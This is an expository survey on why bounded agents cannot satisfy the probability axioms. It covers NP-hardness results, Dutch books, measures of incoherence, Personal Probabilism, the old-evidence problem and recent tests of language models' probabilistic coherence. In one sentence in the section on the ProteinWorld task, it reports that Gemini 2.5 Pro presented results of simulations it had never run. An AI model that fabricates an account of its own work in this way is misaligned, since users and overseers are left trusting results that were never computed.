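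A dogmatic agent can still satisfy the axioms with little computation. It picks a truth value for each basic statement, then gives a credence of 1 to every compound statement that comes out true and 0 to every other. Working out the truth value of a compound statement takes little longer than reading it. The agent is safe from Dutch books, but it is certain about things like tomorrow's weather and the winner of every future election.

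An open-minded agent, which gives a positive credence to every statement that could be true, cannot use this shortcut. Its credence in a statement is above 0 exactly when at least one row of the truth table makes the statement true. Deciding whether such a row exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to NP and that a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every other problem in NP. So unless P equals NP, the agent has no polynomial-time method of telling whether its credence in a statement should be 0.

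The difficulty remains under looser representations of belief. Some theories describe an agent by a set of probability functions and define a statement's upper probability as the highest probability that any function in the set gives it. *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities* (2014) uses the same connection with satisfiability to prove that deciding whether a set of claims about upper probabilities can be true together is NP-complete.

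An agent may also need to check whether the credences its evidence has fixed are consistent with each other. Suppose it gives A a credence of 0.8, B 0.3, and "B, or not A" 0.6. These are inconsistent, because "not A" must have a credence of 0.2, so "B, or not A" can have at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. In general, credences are consistent if some assignment of probabilities to the possible worlds gives every statement its stated credence. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that checking this is NP-complete even when each statement uses "or" to connect at most two basic statements or their negations. Ordinary satisfiability is easy for statements of that form, so the difficulty comes from the probabilities.

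Their proof turns a colouring puzzle into a set of credences. An exam timetable illustrates the same idea. There are three time slots, and two exams clash if some student is taking both. Someone who has not seen the timetable might reasonably believe the following:

- each exam has a probability of 1/3 of being in each slot;
- no exam is in two slots;
- no two clashing exams are in the same slot.

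They are certain of the last two claims. If their credences are coherent, every world with positive probability puts each exam in exactly one slot, because the three probabilities for an exam add up to 1 and the slots do not overlap. Any such world is a timetable without clashes. Conversely, if such a timetable exists, rotating its three slots gives two more, and giving each of the three timetables a probability of 1/3 produces the credences on the list.

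So this person's credences are probabilistically coherent if and only if a timetable without clashes exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. If four exams all clash with one another, a bookmaker can sell the person four tickets, each paying $1 if a different one of those exams is in the first slot, for about $1.33 in total, and will never have to pay out more than $1. With hundreds of exams, an incoherence may be much harder to find.

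If credences satisfy the probability axioms, there is a short proof that they do. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that for *m* statements, at most *m* + 1 worlds need a positive probability, so anyone given those worlds and their probabilities can check the sums. Credences can also be checked in polynomial time if each statement involves at most two basic ones and the connections between basic statements form no cycles. But an agent limited to such beliefs has to do without most of the connections that make beliefs useful.

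By de Finetti's theorem, credences are incoherent exactly when a Dutch book against them exists. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes that deciding whether credences are coherent is therefore equivalent to deciding whether there is a Dutch book against them. A bookmaker looking for a Dutch book thus faces the same hard problem as the person who holds the credences, and the theorem assumes that the bookmaker can solve it.

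These hardness results require only the assumption that P and NP differ.

### One lottery with two descriptions

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem runs into the same difficulty before any of its axioms apply. Consider two offers:

- $100 for certain;
- $100 if the sixth decimal of π is 2, and nothing otherwise.

Since the sixth decimal is 2, both offers pay $100 with probability 1, and the theory counts them as the same lottery. An agent that has not worked out the digit may strictly prefer the certain $100. This preference does not violate independence or continuity, but the theory cannot express it, because in the theory an agent cannot strictly prefer a lottery to itself.

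Savage's framework has the same problem. If all the states are logically possible, both offers yield $100 in every state, so they are the same act.

An agent with this preference will also accept a sure loss. Suppose it owns the conditional offer, has a credence of 0.1 in the digit 2, and values money in proportion to the amount. It then considers the offer worth $10, so it will agree to pay $50 to swap it for the certain $100, which leaves it with $50. If it had kept the offer, it would have had $100 in every logically possible world, so the swap leaves it $50 worse off in all of them.

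The preference makes sense, and expected utility predicts it, if we describe the conditional offer by the agent's own credences, as a lottery with a 0.1 chance of $100. But the theorem requires the numbers in a lottery to be probabilities, and the probability axioms do not allow a credence of 0.1 in a logical consequence of facts the agent is certain of.

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, trace the problem to the habit of treating an event and its description as the same thing. The agent in their theory ranks written instructions such as "if *t* then choose *a*, else choose *b*", where *t* is a test. An economist may think two tests describe the same event while the agent thinks they describe different ones. The theory can therefore model framing effects, in which people respond differently to equivalent descriptions of a choice. For example, a patient might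 accept an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it, but refuse it when told that 10% die.

Most people would call the patient's preference a mistake, because the two descriptions are obviously equivalent. A preference between the two offers of $100 is easier to excuse, and it would seem entirely sensible if the condition concerned the quadrillionth decimal. The standard theory cannot distinguish these cases, because it treats all equivalent descriptions as identical, no matter how hard the equivalence is to see.

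Even an agent that recognises every lottery may be unable to maximise expected utility, because comparing whole combinations of choices takes too much calculation. The economist Modibo Camara, in *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), considers people who make many decisions at once, such as an investor choosing among thousands of shares. Suppose income from one share is as good as the same income from another. Unless P equals NP, maximising expected utility in polynomial time is then possible only if the utility function has the form

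*u*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = *f*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*xₙ*).

The investor must in effect consider each share separately. This excludes the common case of someone who cares about total income and values each extra dollar less as the total rises.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, which matters even if most real decisions are easier, because the VNM axioms define rationality as making the right choice every time. *Tractable Choice* (Camara) illustrates this with an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the other 1%. Stopping it after a minute and settling for less than the best would be sensible, but it wouldn't meet the VNM standard. The same argument applies to the probability axioms, which also apply to difficult truths.

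Camara also proves that complying with the axioms can make an agent worse off by its own standards, which is the harm that coherence arguments attribute to violating them. The proof relies on an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. For many natural objectives, an agent limited to polynomial time cannot guarantee itself any fixed share of the best possible expected payoff while choosing as if it were maximising *any* utility function. If it gives up the VNM axioms, it can guarantee itself at least half of that payoff.

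### The dilemma

Four claims, each plausible by itself, cannot all be true:

- An agent whose credences violate the probability axioms will accept bets that lose money in every logically possible world.
- An agent that will accept such bets is irrational.
- No agent with limited computing power obeys the axioms, apart from absurdly dogmatic ones such as the program that is certain that 0 = 1.
- Some agents with limited computing power are rational, and they are not absurdly dogmatic.

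The claim about bets is a theorem if we grant the usual link between credences and betting prices. The claim about limited agents follows from the computability results if it concerns a general method for answering questions of arithmetic. For shorter lists of questions, it is true in practice because answering them all would take too much computation. So either a sure loss does not show that an agent is irrational, or no possible agent with limited computing power is rational unless it is absurdly dogmatic.

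An agent that accepts arithmetic and has to give a credence in whatever sentence it meets cannot satisfy the probability axioms by trying harder, and nobody could build one that does. It is not enough to reply that people often fall short of ideals such as honesty, because a person who lies could have told the truth each time.

Some philosophers, such as Declan Smithies, keep logical omniscience as a requirement of *ideal* rationality. They deny that limited agents can be fully rational, but can add that some come closer to the ideal than others. Hacking denies that a loss in every *logically* possible world makes an agent irrational, and asks instead whether the agent loses in every world it has not yet ruled out. Garrabrant and colleagues reject the same claim because they think an agent needs to be safe only from bookmakers whose strategies an efficient algorithm could carry out. One can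 also deny that a sure loss is a fault when avoiding it would have cost more than the loss itself. Savage made this complaint about computing a digit of π to win a small prize.

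## Keeping probability as the standard and measuring departures from it

One answer to the dilemma is to keep the probability axioms unchanged and treat them as an ideal. Some agents come closer to it than others, and closer is supposed to be better. A defender of this view has to explain why the ideal includes certainty about logic, how to measure an agent's distance from the ideal, and what the agent gains by reducing that distance.

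### Logical omniscience as an ideal

Smithies (2015) argues in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* that an ideally rational agent would be logically omniscient. Smithies thus rejects the view that logical omniscience is merely a convenient falsehood that comes with the mathematics, as when biologists sometimes treat the size of an animal population as if it could be a fraction because the error does no harm.

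The philosopher Richard Foley had objected that people also fall short of knowing every empirical fact and can come closer to knowing them all, yet nobody says that an ideally rational person would know how every coin will land. Smithies replies that logic is different. If a demon makes someone see a lake that is not there, they are mistaken but may still be perfectly rational. But the demon damages their rationality if it makes contradictions seem true and they believe them for that reason.

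The example is persuasive for blatant errors, but it shows only that a rational person cannot be wrong about too much logic. To extend this conclusion to certainty about every logical truth, Smithies distinguishes an ordinary standard of rationality, which allows for human limits, from an ideal one, which does not. On this account, the truth of a logical claim is enough to justify certainty in it, and reasoning only enables people to use that justification. Smithies would extend the account to arithmetic. Someone who has never calculated the sixth decimal of π would then already have a justification for being certain that it is 2, though they could not tell whether it was 2 or 7 until they did the calculation.

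Pettigrew mainly proposes to judge agents by the worlds they have not yet ruled out, but still requires logical omniscience of ideal agents, which have no limits on computation or storage. The argument for this requirement uses I. J. Good's theorem that looking at free information before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. An agent that could calculate a digit of π for free would therefore have no good reason to guess it.

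The probabilistic ideal is easier to understand as what an agent would achieve if thinking took no time or computation. However, we could not reach it by building larger computers, because no program can give suitable credences to every sentence of arithmetic.

### Moving partway

Even if logical omniscience is the ideal, moving partway towards it need not be an improvement. Suppose a student has a credence of 0.5 in a mathematical statement and 0.5 in its negation. The statement is a theorem, so an ideal agent would have credences of 1 and 0. After a hint from a teacher, the student raises the first credence to 0.9 but forgets to lower the second. This brings them closer to the ideal, reducing their squared error from 0.50 to 0.26. But before the hint, only a bookmaker who knew that the statement was a theorem could be sure of winning money from them. Now any bookmaker can sell them $1 tickets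 on the statement and its negation for a total of $1.40, and will have to pay out on only one.

Daoust raises a different difficulty in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Suppose one participant reads about the experiment, realises that they make such mistakes, and starts relying on other people for problems in logic. To measure how close this participant is to the ideal, we should compare them with an ideal agent who has the same evidence. But no ideal agent could know that it makes such mistakes, so we cannot make the comparison.

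Daoust considers limiting the comparison to requirements that do not depend on evidence, such as the probability axioms, but finds this too narrow to justify Bayesian ideals in general. It is enough for measuring incoherence, though, because we can work out how far a set of credences is from satisfying the axioms without asking what an ideal agent would know.

### The assistant who hides the question

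Savage's remark about the digits of π left his successors with a challenge: how can a theory of probability represent someone who learns by thinking or calculating? Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane of Carnegie Mellon University took this up in a 2012 paper. They first examine a device of Good's, in which a statistician has an assistant, the "stooge", who conceals part of the problem. It works like this for the sixth decimal of π:

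1. The assistant picks random points in a square with sides of length 1, and counts how many are within a distance of 1 from a particular corner. Those points fill a quarter of a circle, so the chance of a hit is π/4.
2. The assistant tells the statistician how many points there were and how many were hits. The assistant adds that every point had the same chance θ of being a hit, but does not mention that θ is π/4.
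3. The statistician starts with credences spread over all values of θ between 0 and 1, and updates them by conditionalization.
4. The assistant asks for the probability that the sixth decimal of 4θ is 2.

With 10¹⁶ points, the answer is above 0.999. The estimate of 4θ then has a typical error of about 0.000000016, and the true value of 3.14159265… is about 0.00000035 from the nearest number with a different sixth decimal. With 10¹³ points, the typical error would be about 0.0000005, too large to settle the digit. The statistician obeys the probability axioms throughout, because as far as they know θ could have any value.

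Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane are dissatisfied with this method because it works only while the statistician is ignorant of something relevant. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019) describes this as a failure of total evidence, the principle that credences should reflect everything an agent knows. Once the statistician learns that θ is π/4, the axioms require a credence of 1 that the digit is 2, and the 10¹⁶ points no longer matter. A person working alone would have to know that the question was about π to set up the experiment, and then ignore that knowledge to learn from the result. It is also hard to think of an experiment that an assistant could run for a question like P versus NP.

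### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and his colleagues prefer to accept that a person who is unsure about mathematics is incoherent, and to measure how incoherent the person is. Their measure, which they introduced in 1999, is the guaranteed loss divided by the size of the bets. The division is needed because a bookmaker can make the loss from any Dutch book as large as they like by raising the stakes.

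The person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain loses 20 cents on a pair of $1 tickets. There are several ways to scale this loss:

- Divided by the total stake of $2, it is 0.1.
- Divided by the largest single stake, $1, it is 0.2.
- Divided by the $1.20 that the person pays, it is about 0.17.

With the total stake, the result is the smallest *d* for which the agent could become coherent by changing each credence by at most *d*. Here, lowering both credences by 0.1 is enough.

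The choice of scale can affect who counts as more incoherent. Suppose the same person also has a credence of 0.6 that their train will be late and 0.6 that it will not. Their incoherence is still 0.1 when scaled by the total stake, because no credence has to change by more than that to make them coherent, but it doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 when scaled by the largest single stake. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares several such measures and argues that one betting measure, with a matching measure of distance, best captures overall incoherence.

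A measure of this kind can guide an agent that is already incoherent. Suppose the person with the rain credences must price a ticket that pays $1 if it rains or does not rain. Adding their two credences gives a price of $1.20, which would raise their incoherence (scaled by the total stake) from 0.1 to 0.2. A price of $1 leaves it at 0.1. The person can therefore avoid becoming more incoherent even if they do not know how to repair their credences about rain.

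The measure can also represent learning by calculation. Someone who gives each possible value of the sixth decimal of π a credence of 0.1 has an incoherence of 0.9, since they would sell a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 2 for 10 cents and lose 90 cents, because the digit is 2. If they start calculating and their credence in 2 rises to 0.8, their incoherence falls to 0.2. This answers Savage's challenge in a way, because the theory can now describe a person who is partly right about mathematics.

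However, we can calculate these numbers only because we know the digit. An agent that is unsure about the quadrillionth decimal cannot calculate its own incoherence without first computing the digit, and by then it no longer needs the measure. Caution also does not lower expected incoherence. The dogmatic agent, which is certain of a 7, has an incoherence of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being right, its expected incoherence is 0.9, the same as for the cautious agent, which gives each value 0.1. Expected squared error, by contrast, is lower for the cautious agent.

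### What an agent gains by being less incoherent

If the axioms are an ideal for limited agents, even a small reduction in incoherence should benefit them. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, prove that for suitable pairs of incoherence and inaccuracy measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One such way is to move straight towards the nearest coherent credences, which in the rain case are 0.5 and 0.5. Halfway there, at 0.55 and 0.55, the squared error is 0.505 whether or not it rains, compared with 0.52 for the original credences.

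Other ways of becoming less incoherent can reduce accuracy. If the person switches to 0.8 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, the two credences add up to 1.1 instead of 1.2, which halves their incoherence. But if it stays dry, their squared error rises from 0.52 to 1.13. De Bona and Staffel therefore conclude that valuing accuracy and valuing coherence are compatible but not equivalent.

Being less incoherent can also reduce betting losses. According to Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel has shown that every incoherent agent could move its credences slightly towards coherence in some way that is certain to make them more accurate and the agent less exploitable. Konek accepts the strategy with a small correction. Moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55, for example, improves accuracy and halves the guaranteed loss.

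A separate problem is how an incoherent agent should respond to new evidence, because conditionalization is not defined for incoherent credences. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) extend Lewis's betting argument to say what a good updating plan must be like, whether or not the agent starts out coherent.

These results give the person with the rain credences a good reason to change them, since they can see both the conflict and how to repair it. The results are less helpful for uncertainty about mathematics. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in each value of a remote digit of π would also benefit from some nudge, but they cannot tell which one. Suppose they move a tenth of the way towards certainty of a 7, so that 7 gets 0.19 and every other digit gets 0.09. If the digit is a 7, their squared error falls from 0.90 to about 0.73. If it is anything else, the error rises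 to about 0.93. Only one of the ten such moves is an improvement, and finding it requires computing the digit.

### Measuring language models

Researchers have recently applied these measures to language models, which will give probabilities for thousands of related statements at little cost. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes scoring a model by the largest loss that a bookmaker could guarantee, per dollar of total stake. The method first lists every possible combination of outcomes for a set of events. If *pᵢ* is the model's probability for event *i*, and *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 when event *i* happens in possibility *j* and 0 otherwise, the score is

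max over *b* of min over *j* of Σ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*), with Σ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1.

Here *bᵢ* is the bookmaker's stake on event *i*, and a negative stake means selling the ticket to the model. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, the best stakes are −½ and −½, and the score is 0.1. Finding the best stakes is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently without knowing which events happen. But the list of possibilities can double with each additional basic statement, so the method is practical only for a small set of events or for events with simple relations.

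Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied it to forecasts of share prices. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in certain ranges. The questions covered four basic ranges and 14 events built from them, and the models answered each in a separate session. In one case GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 for the two combined. By staking a third of a dollar on each of the three events, a bookmaker could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents.

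Over 100 combinations of stock and date, the average score ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B became more incoherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Some irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", also made it significantly more incoherent, sometimes by a factor of ten.

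Spotting the conflict between the three probabilities takes only addition, and GPT-OSS-120B almost stopped making such errors when it saw all 14 questions together. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with 30 sets of questions about future events. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B answered related questions in separate chats, more than half of their answers were open to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and axiom. In a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set out of 30 for Gemma.

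Whether separate chats with the same model should count as one agent is debatable. If they are separate agents, disagreement between them is no more irrational than disagreement between two people. But a bookmaker could still profit by betting with both, and a company that uses the model for its forecasts would bear the loss.

Other tests also used simple relations between probabilities. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked several older models about claims and their negations. GPT-4o's two probabilities added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 in 59 of 100 pairs. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used questions that take two steps to answer. A model given the answer to the first step should be at least as confident as one that must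 work out both. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was less confident in 31% of cases. The study measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, so some small reversals may be due to chance.

Matta and colleagues also point out that a model can be incoherent even if it is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 70% are true. Andrews stresses that coherence does not make a model's beliefs or aims good.

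### Training a model against a bookmaker

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, suggests why models that learn by predicting text might contradict themselves from one prompt to another. Suppose a body of text has two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. The first author wrote 80% of the passages in one style and 20% of the passages in another. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. A bookmaker can then sell it a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 80 cents in the first style, and buy the ticket back for 20 cents in the second. More data would not help, because the predictor is already right about the text. The bookmaker profits because a user's choice of style, unlike an author's, is not evidence about the claim.

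Dragonevskiy therefore trained a model with a penalty equal to the profit a bookmaker could guarantee using only two kinds of bet. The first exploits inconsistent probabilities for a statement and its negation. The second exploits different answers to the same question in two formats, yes or no in Russian and true or false in English. With a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the penalty nearly eliminated losses from the first kind of bet on new statements. But two of the four training runs failed, because the model could avoid the penalty by giving everything a probability of 0.5, or by being consistently certain of statements regardless of whether they were true.

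A second experiment also penalised the model's squared error on statements with known answers. Eight of ten runs then met the criteria for stability, and accuracy on new factual questions was 85%, compared with 83% for models trained on the factual task alone. A later experiment separated the effects of the two penalties:

| Guaranteed loss | Factual task alone | With squared-error penalty | With both penalties |
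|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and negation (median) | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Two formats (mean) | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The squared-error penalty produced part of the improvement on negations, but only the bookmaker's penalty made the answers agree across formats. The improvement extended to some three-statement comparisons that were not used in training, such as inferring that A is higher than C if A is higher than B and B is higher than C. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs collapsed under the original settings, but a few later runs with different settings did not.

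Dragonevskiy also tried repairing an untrained model's answers by moving them to the nearest coherent ones. The share of correct answers rose from 53% to 61% for statements and their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% for pairs of formats. Both results are consistent with the theorems on accuracy, which guarantee a lower squared error but not more answers on the correct side of one half.

The untrained 7-billion-parameter model looked almost perfectly coherent on most of the original tests, partly because it gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1. It resembled the dogmatic agent that satisfies the axioms by picking a truth value for everything. This is a reason not to use low incoherence as the only measure of a good reasoner.

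Dragonevskiy's bookmaker looks for conflicts among two or three statements at a time. Checking for such conflicts takes polynomial time for any fixed limit on the number of statements compared at once, whereas checking complete coherence is NP-complete. The experiments show that training can remove obvious contradictions, but they did not test the relations that make coherence hard for limited agents.

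### When the right answer takes calculation

The study by Filbry and colleagues comes closer to testing those relations. In their ProteinWorld task, a model has to identify an invented type of protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and the full rules for how each type of protein behaves, which together determine the correct probabilities after each experiment. These can be calculated with an exact formula in a simple version of the task, but a hard version has no such formula, and the practical method is to run many simulations.

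Models that had to answer immediately did badly even on the simple version. By the end, each gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments did. When Gemma 4 31B could reason step by step before answering, it matched the ideal agent. On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and classified it as having no exact solution, but then reported the results of simulations it had never run. When it could write and run Python code, it ran the simulations and came close to the correct probabilities.

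## Weakening the standard to what the agent can rule out

If someone gives each possible value of the sixth decimal of π a credence of 0.1, a bookmaker who knows that the digit is 2 can be sure of winning 90 cents from them. A bookmaker who has not calculated the digit cannot tell which one to bet on. Someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is more exposed, because anyone who knows those two credences can work out how to win 20 cents whether or not it rains.

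Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that only a loss like the one on the rain tickets reveals a fault. On this view, an agent is irrational if someone who knows its credences, but otherwise knows no more than it does, could be sure of winning money from it. Losing to a better mathematician shows only that the opponent knew more, as does losing to someone who has already seen tomorrow's weather. Hacking therefore keeps the Dutch book argument but changes which worlds the agent must lose in to count as irrational.

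### Worlds that are still open

The new list contains the personally possible worlds, which are the complete ways things could be that the agent has not yet ruled out. Pettigrew, who extends Hacking's idea, lets an agent rule out worlds by observation, reasoning or any other mental process. Someone who sees a goat in front of them rules out the worlds with no goat there. A student who completes the truth table for Peirce's law rules out the worlds where the law is false. Until then, those worlds stay on the student's list, although they are logically impossible. Someone who has never seen a proof that there are infinitely many primes may have a world on their list where the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes.

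Pettigrew defends this list by comparing ignorance of logic with ignorance that nobody would call irrational. The activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture. On a common philosophical view, Carmichael and Ture are the same person in every world that is really possible. People who haven't heard about the name change may accept bets that lose in all of those worlds, but only because they lack a piece of information. Pettigrew thinks that someone who hasn't reasoned far enough to rule out a logically impossible world is in a similar position. On this account, being rational means doing the best one can with limited resources, as judged from one's own limited viewpoint.

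The theory requires only that each world, even a logically impossible one, make every statement in which the agent has a credence either true or false, so we can treat each world as a row of ones and zeros. By de Finetti's theorem, credences avoid a Dutch book exactly when they are a weighted average of the rows. The proof is geometric and doesn't assume that the rows are logically consistent, so we can apply the theorem to the rows for the personally possible worlds. Pettigrew calls the resulting norm Personal Probabilism. It requires an agent's credences to be a weighted average of the rows for its personally possible worlds.

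The accuracy argument leads to the same norm, because the theorem of Predd and colleagues also holds for any list of rows. An agent's credences violate the norm exactly when some alternative credences are more accurate in every world the agent has not ruled out.

For the person who has not calculated the sixth decimal, there are ten rows, one for each digit. A credence of 0.1 in each digit is the equally weighted average of these rows, so the norm allows it. The norm does not allow a credence of 0.2 in each digit. The person knows that exactly one digit is right, and a bookmaker who knows only that can sell them all ten tickets for $2 and pay back $1.

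### A connection the agent has not noticed

Pettigrew illustrates the norm with three statements, A, B and C, where C in fact means "A or B". We can imagine that C is a long formula whose meaning takes some effort to work out. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B. The credences it may have in C depend on how much it has noticed:

| What the agent has worked out | Rows left for A, B and C | Credence allowed in C |
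|---|---|---|
| No connection between the statements | All eight combinations of 1 and 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| C means "A or B" | (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Also, A and B exclude each other | (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0) | 0.9 |

Once the agent sees what C means, its credence in C must be at least 0.5, because C is true in every remaining world where A is true. It can be at most 0.9, the sum of the credences in A and B, because C is true only where A or B is true. If A and B are not both true in any remaining world, the credence in C must be exactly 0.9.

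Suppose the agent's credence in C is 0.3. A bookmaker sells it a $1 ticket on A for 50 cents and buys a $1 ticket on C from it for 30 cents, which leaves the agent 20 cents down. If C means "A or B", the agent never recovers the 20 cents, since it owes a dollar on C whenever it wins a dollar on A. But an agent that has not noticed the connection still considers it possible that A is true and C is false, in which case it would make 80 cents, so it cannot tell that the bets are bad.

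The accuracy argument leads to the same conclusion. Once the agent knows what C means, four worlds remain, and changing all three credences to 0.4 lowers the total squared error by at least 0.02 in each of them. But in the world where only A is true, the change raises the error from 0.50 to 0.68, so an agent that has not ruled out this world cannot be sure that the change would reduce its error.

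The weakened standard gets closer to the ordinary axioms as the agent learns more logic. Hacking pointed out that once an agent discovers that a statement is a logical truth, it must give that statement a credence of 1. An agent that knows all the logical connections among its statements has ruled out every logically impossible world, so it must satisfy all the ordinary axioms.

### Learning a logical fact

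An agent may learn that a statement it has already considered is true, as when a tutor tells a student that Peirce's law is a logical truth. Personal Probabilism, unlike the original axioms, allows the student to start with a credence below 1 in the law, so conditionalization works as it does for a weather forecast.

Discovering that C means "A or B" does not fit this pattern. The agent has credences only in A, B and C, and none of these statements is about what C means. Adding a fourth statement to describe the connection would only postpone the difficulty, because the agent would then have to work out what the fourth statement meant. The discovery instead removes worlds from the list directly. Pettigrew's rule for such cases, superconditioning, has three steps:

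1. Find weights for the personally possible worlds that produce the agent's present credences.
2. Delete the worlds that the agent has just ruled out.
3. Scale up the remaining weights so that they add up to 1, and take the new average.

Pettigrew extends Lewis's betting argument to this rule. A plan for revising credences after each possible discovery exposes the agent to a guaranteed loss in every personally possible world if and only if no single set of weights produces both the present credences and the planned ones.

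Suppose the agent knows what C means and gives A 0.5 and B 0.4, as before, and C 0.7. The weights must then be 0.2 for both A and B being true, 0.3 for A alone, 0.2 for B alone, and 0.3 for neither. If the agent now discovers that A and B exclude each other, it deletes the 0.2 for both and divides the other weights by 0.8. Its new credences are 0.375 in A, 0.25 in B and 0.625 in C. They obey the addition rule, but C is not at 0.9, because the discovery has also lowered the agent's credences in A and B. The table's 0.9 applies only if those credences stay at 0.5 and 0.4.

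The rule gives much less guidance when the present credences do not determine the weights. An agent with credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 that knows of no connection between the statements has to spread its weight over eight worlds, and many weightings fit those credences. If the only world with any weight where C is true is one where A and B are both false, discovering what C means will lower the credence in C to 0. Under other weightings with the same three credences, the discovery would raise it to 1. A more definite answer would also require credences in combinations of the statements, such as "A is true and C is false".

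### Mercury's orbit

The philosopher Clark Glymour showed in 1980 that ignorance of logic is also a problem for the Bayesian account of science. Scientists often support a new theory with facts that everyone already knows. Einstein's use of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit is an example. If E is the anomaly and *c*(E) is already 1, then

*c*(H given E) = *c*(H and E)/*c*(E) = *c*(H)

for any theory H. Conditionalizing on the anomaly therefore could not have made Einstein more confident in general relativity.

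Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, traces the problem to logical omniscience. A scientist who knew every logical truth would see all the consequences of a new theory on first considering it, and could never discover later that it explained an old observation. Real scientists do make such discoveries. What made Einstein more confident, according to Garber, was learning that the theory implies the anomaly. (If someone designs a theory to fit a known fact, there is no such discovery to make, and the fit should not raise their confidence any further.)

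Garber therefore treats "H implies E" as a statement in which the scientist has a credence below 1, and lets the scientist conditionalize on it. Suppose a scientist who is certain of the anomaly has these credences:

| | H implies E | H does not imply E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The credence in H is 0.4. After the derivation it is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Pettigrew adds that deleting worlds works here only if the worlds also specify whether H implies E. If they specified only whether H and E are true, the discovery that H implies E would delete the world where H is true and E is false. The scientist is already certain of E, so that world already has probability zero, and deleting it changes nothing.

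Garber considers another model, in which scientists need not have probabilistically coherent credences at any given time but should become more coherent as they learn more logic. One of his objections is that this model does not determine the new credence in H, since a scientist could restore coherence by raising or lowering it. Conditionalizing on "H implies E" does determine the new credence, but only because the old credences already specify how the implication bears on H. If the two columns of the table were swapped, the derivation would lower the credence in H from 0.4 to 0.2, and Personal Probabilism would allow this. Garber's approach explains how Einstein's discovery could have supported the theory, but showing that it had to support the theory requires further assumptions.

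Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no solution of this kind can succeed, and that ordinary Bayesian theory already has a straightforward one. Glymour's problem also requires Garber's approach to explain why the anomaly still supports relativity for people who learned of the implication long ago, and whose confidence no longer rises when they think about Mercury. Garber suggests asking whether the anomaly would have raised their confidence if they had not already known about it. This seems sensible and does not rely on ignorance about logic. But it does not explain why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915, the change that Garber's account of logical learning addresses.

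### How much the agent should work out

Personal Probabilism takes the agent's list of worlds as given, so an agent can satisfy it without doing any logic. A defender needs to explain how much reasoning to expect from the agent, to avoid excusing laziness.

In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed local probabilities, which cover only a limited set of sentences that the agent is considering. They have to respect only the logical connections that the agent can prove using sentences from that set. Suppose someone wonders whether 1,001 is prime and considers only the fact that it is odd. About two in seven odd numbers of that size are prime, so a credence of 0.3 is reasonable. If they add the multiplication 7 × 143 = 1,001 to the set, they can prove that the number is not prime, and their credence must fall to 0.

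This makes the agent's obligations more definite, because it must respect the connections it can prove within the stock even if it has not noticed them yet. But an agent can reduce its obligations by considering fewer sentences, so we still need to know when it should consider more. Pettigrew, like Hacking, answers this by weighing the benefits of thinking against its drawbacks, and he uses a theorem of I. J. Good's to do so.

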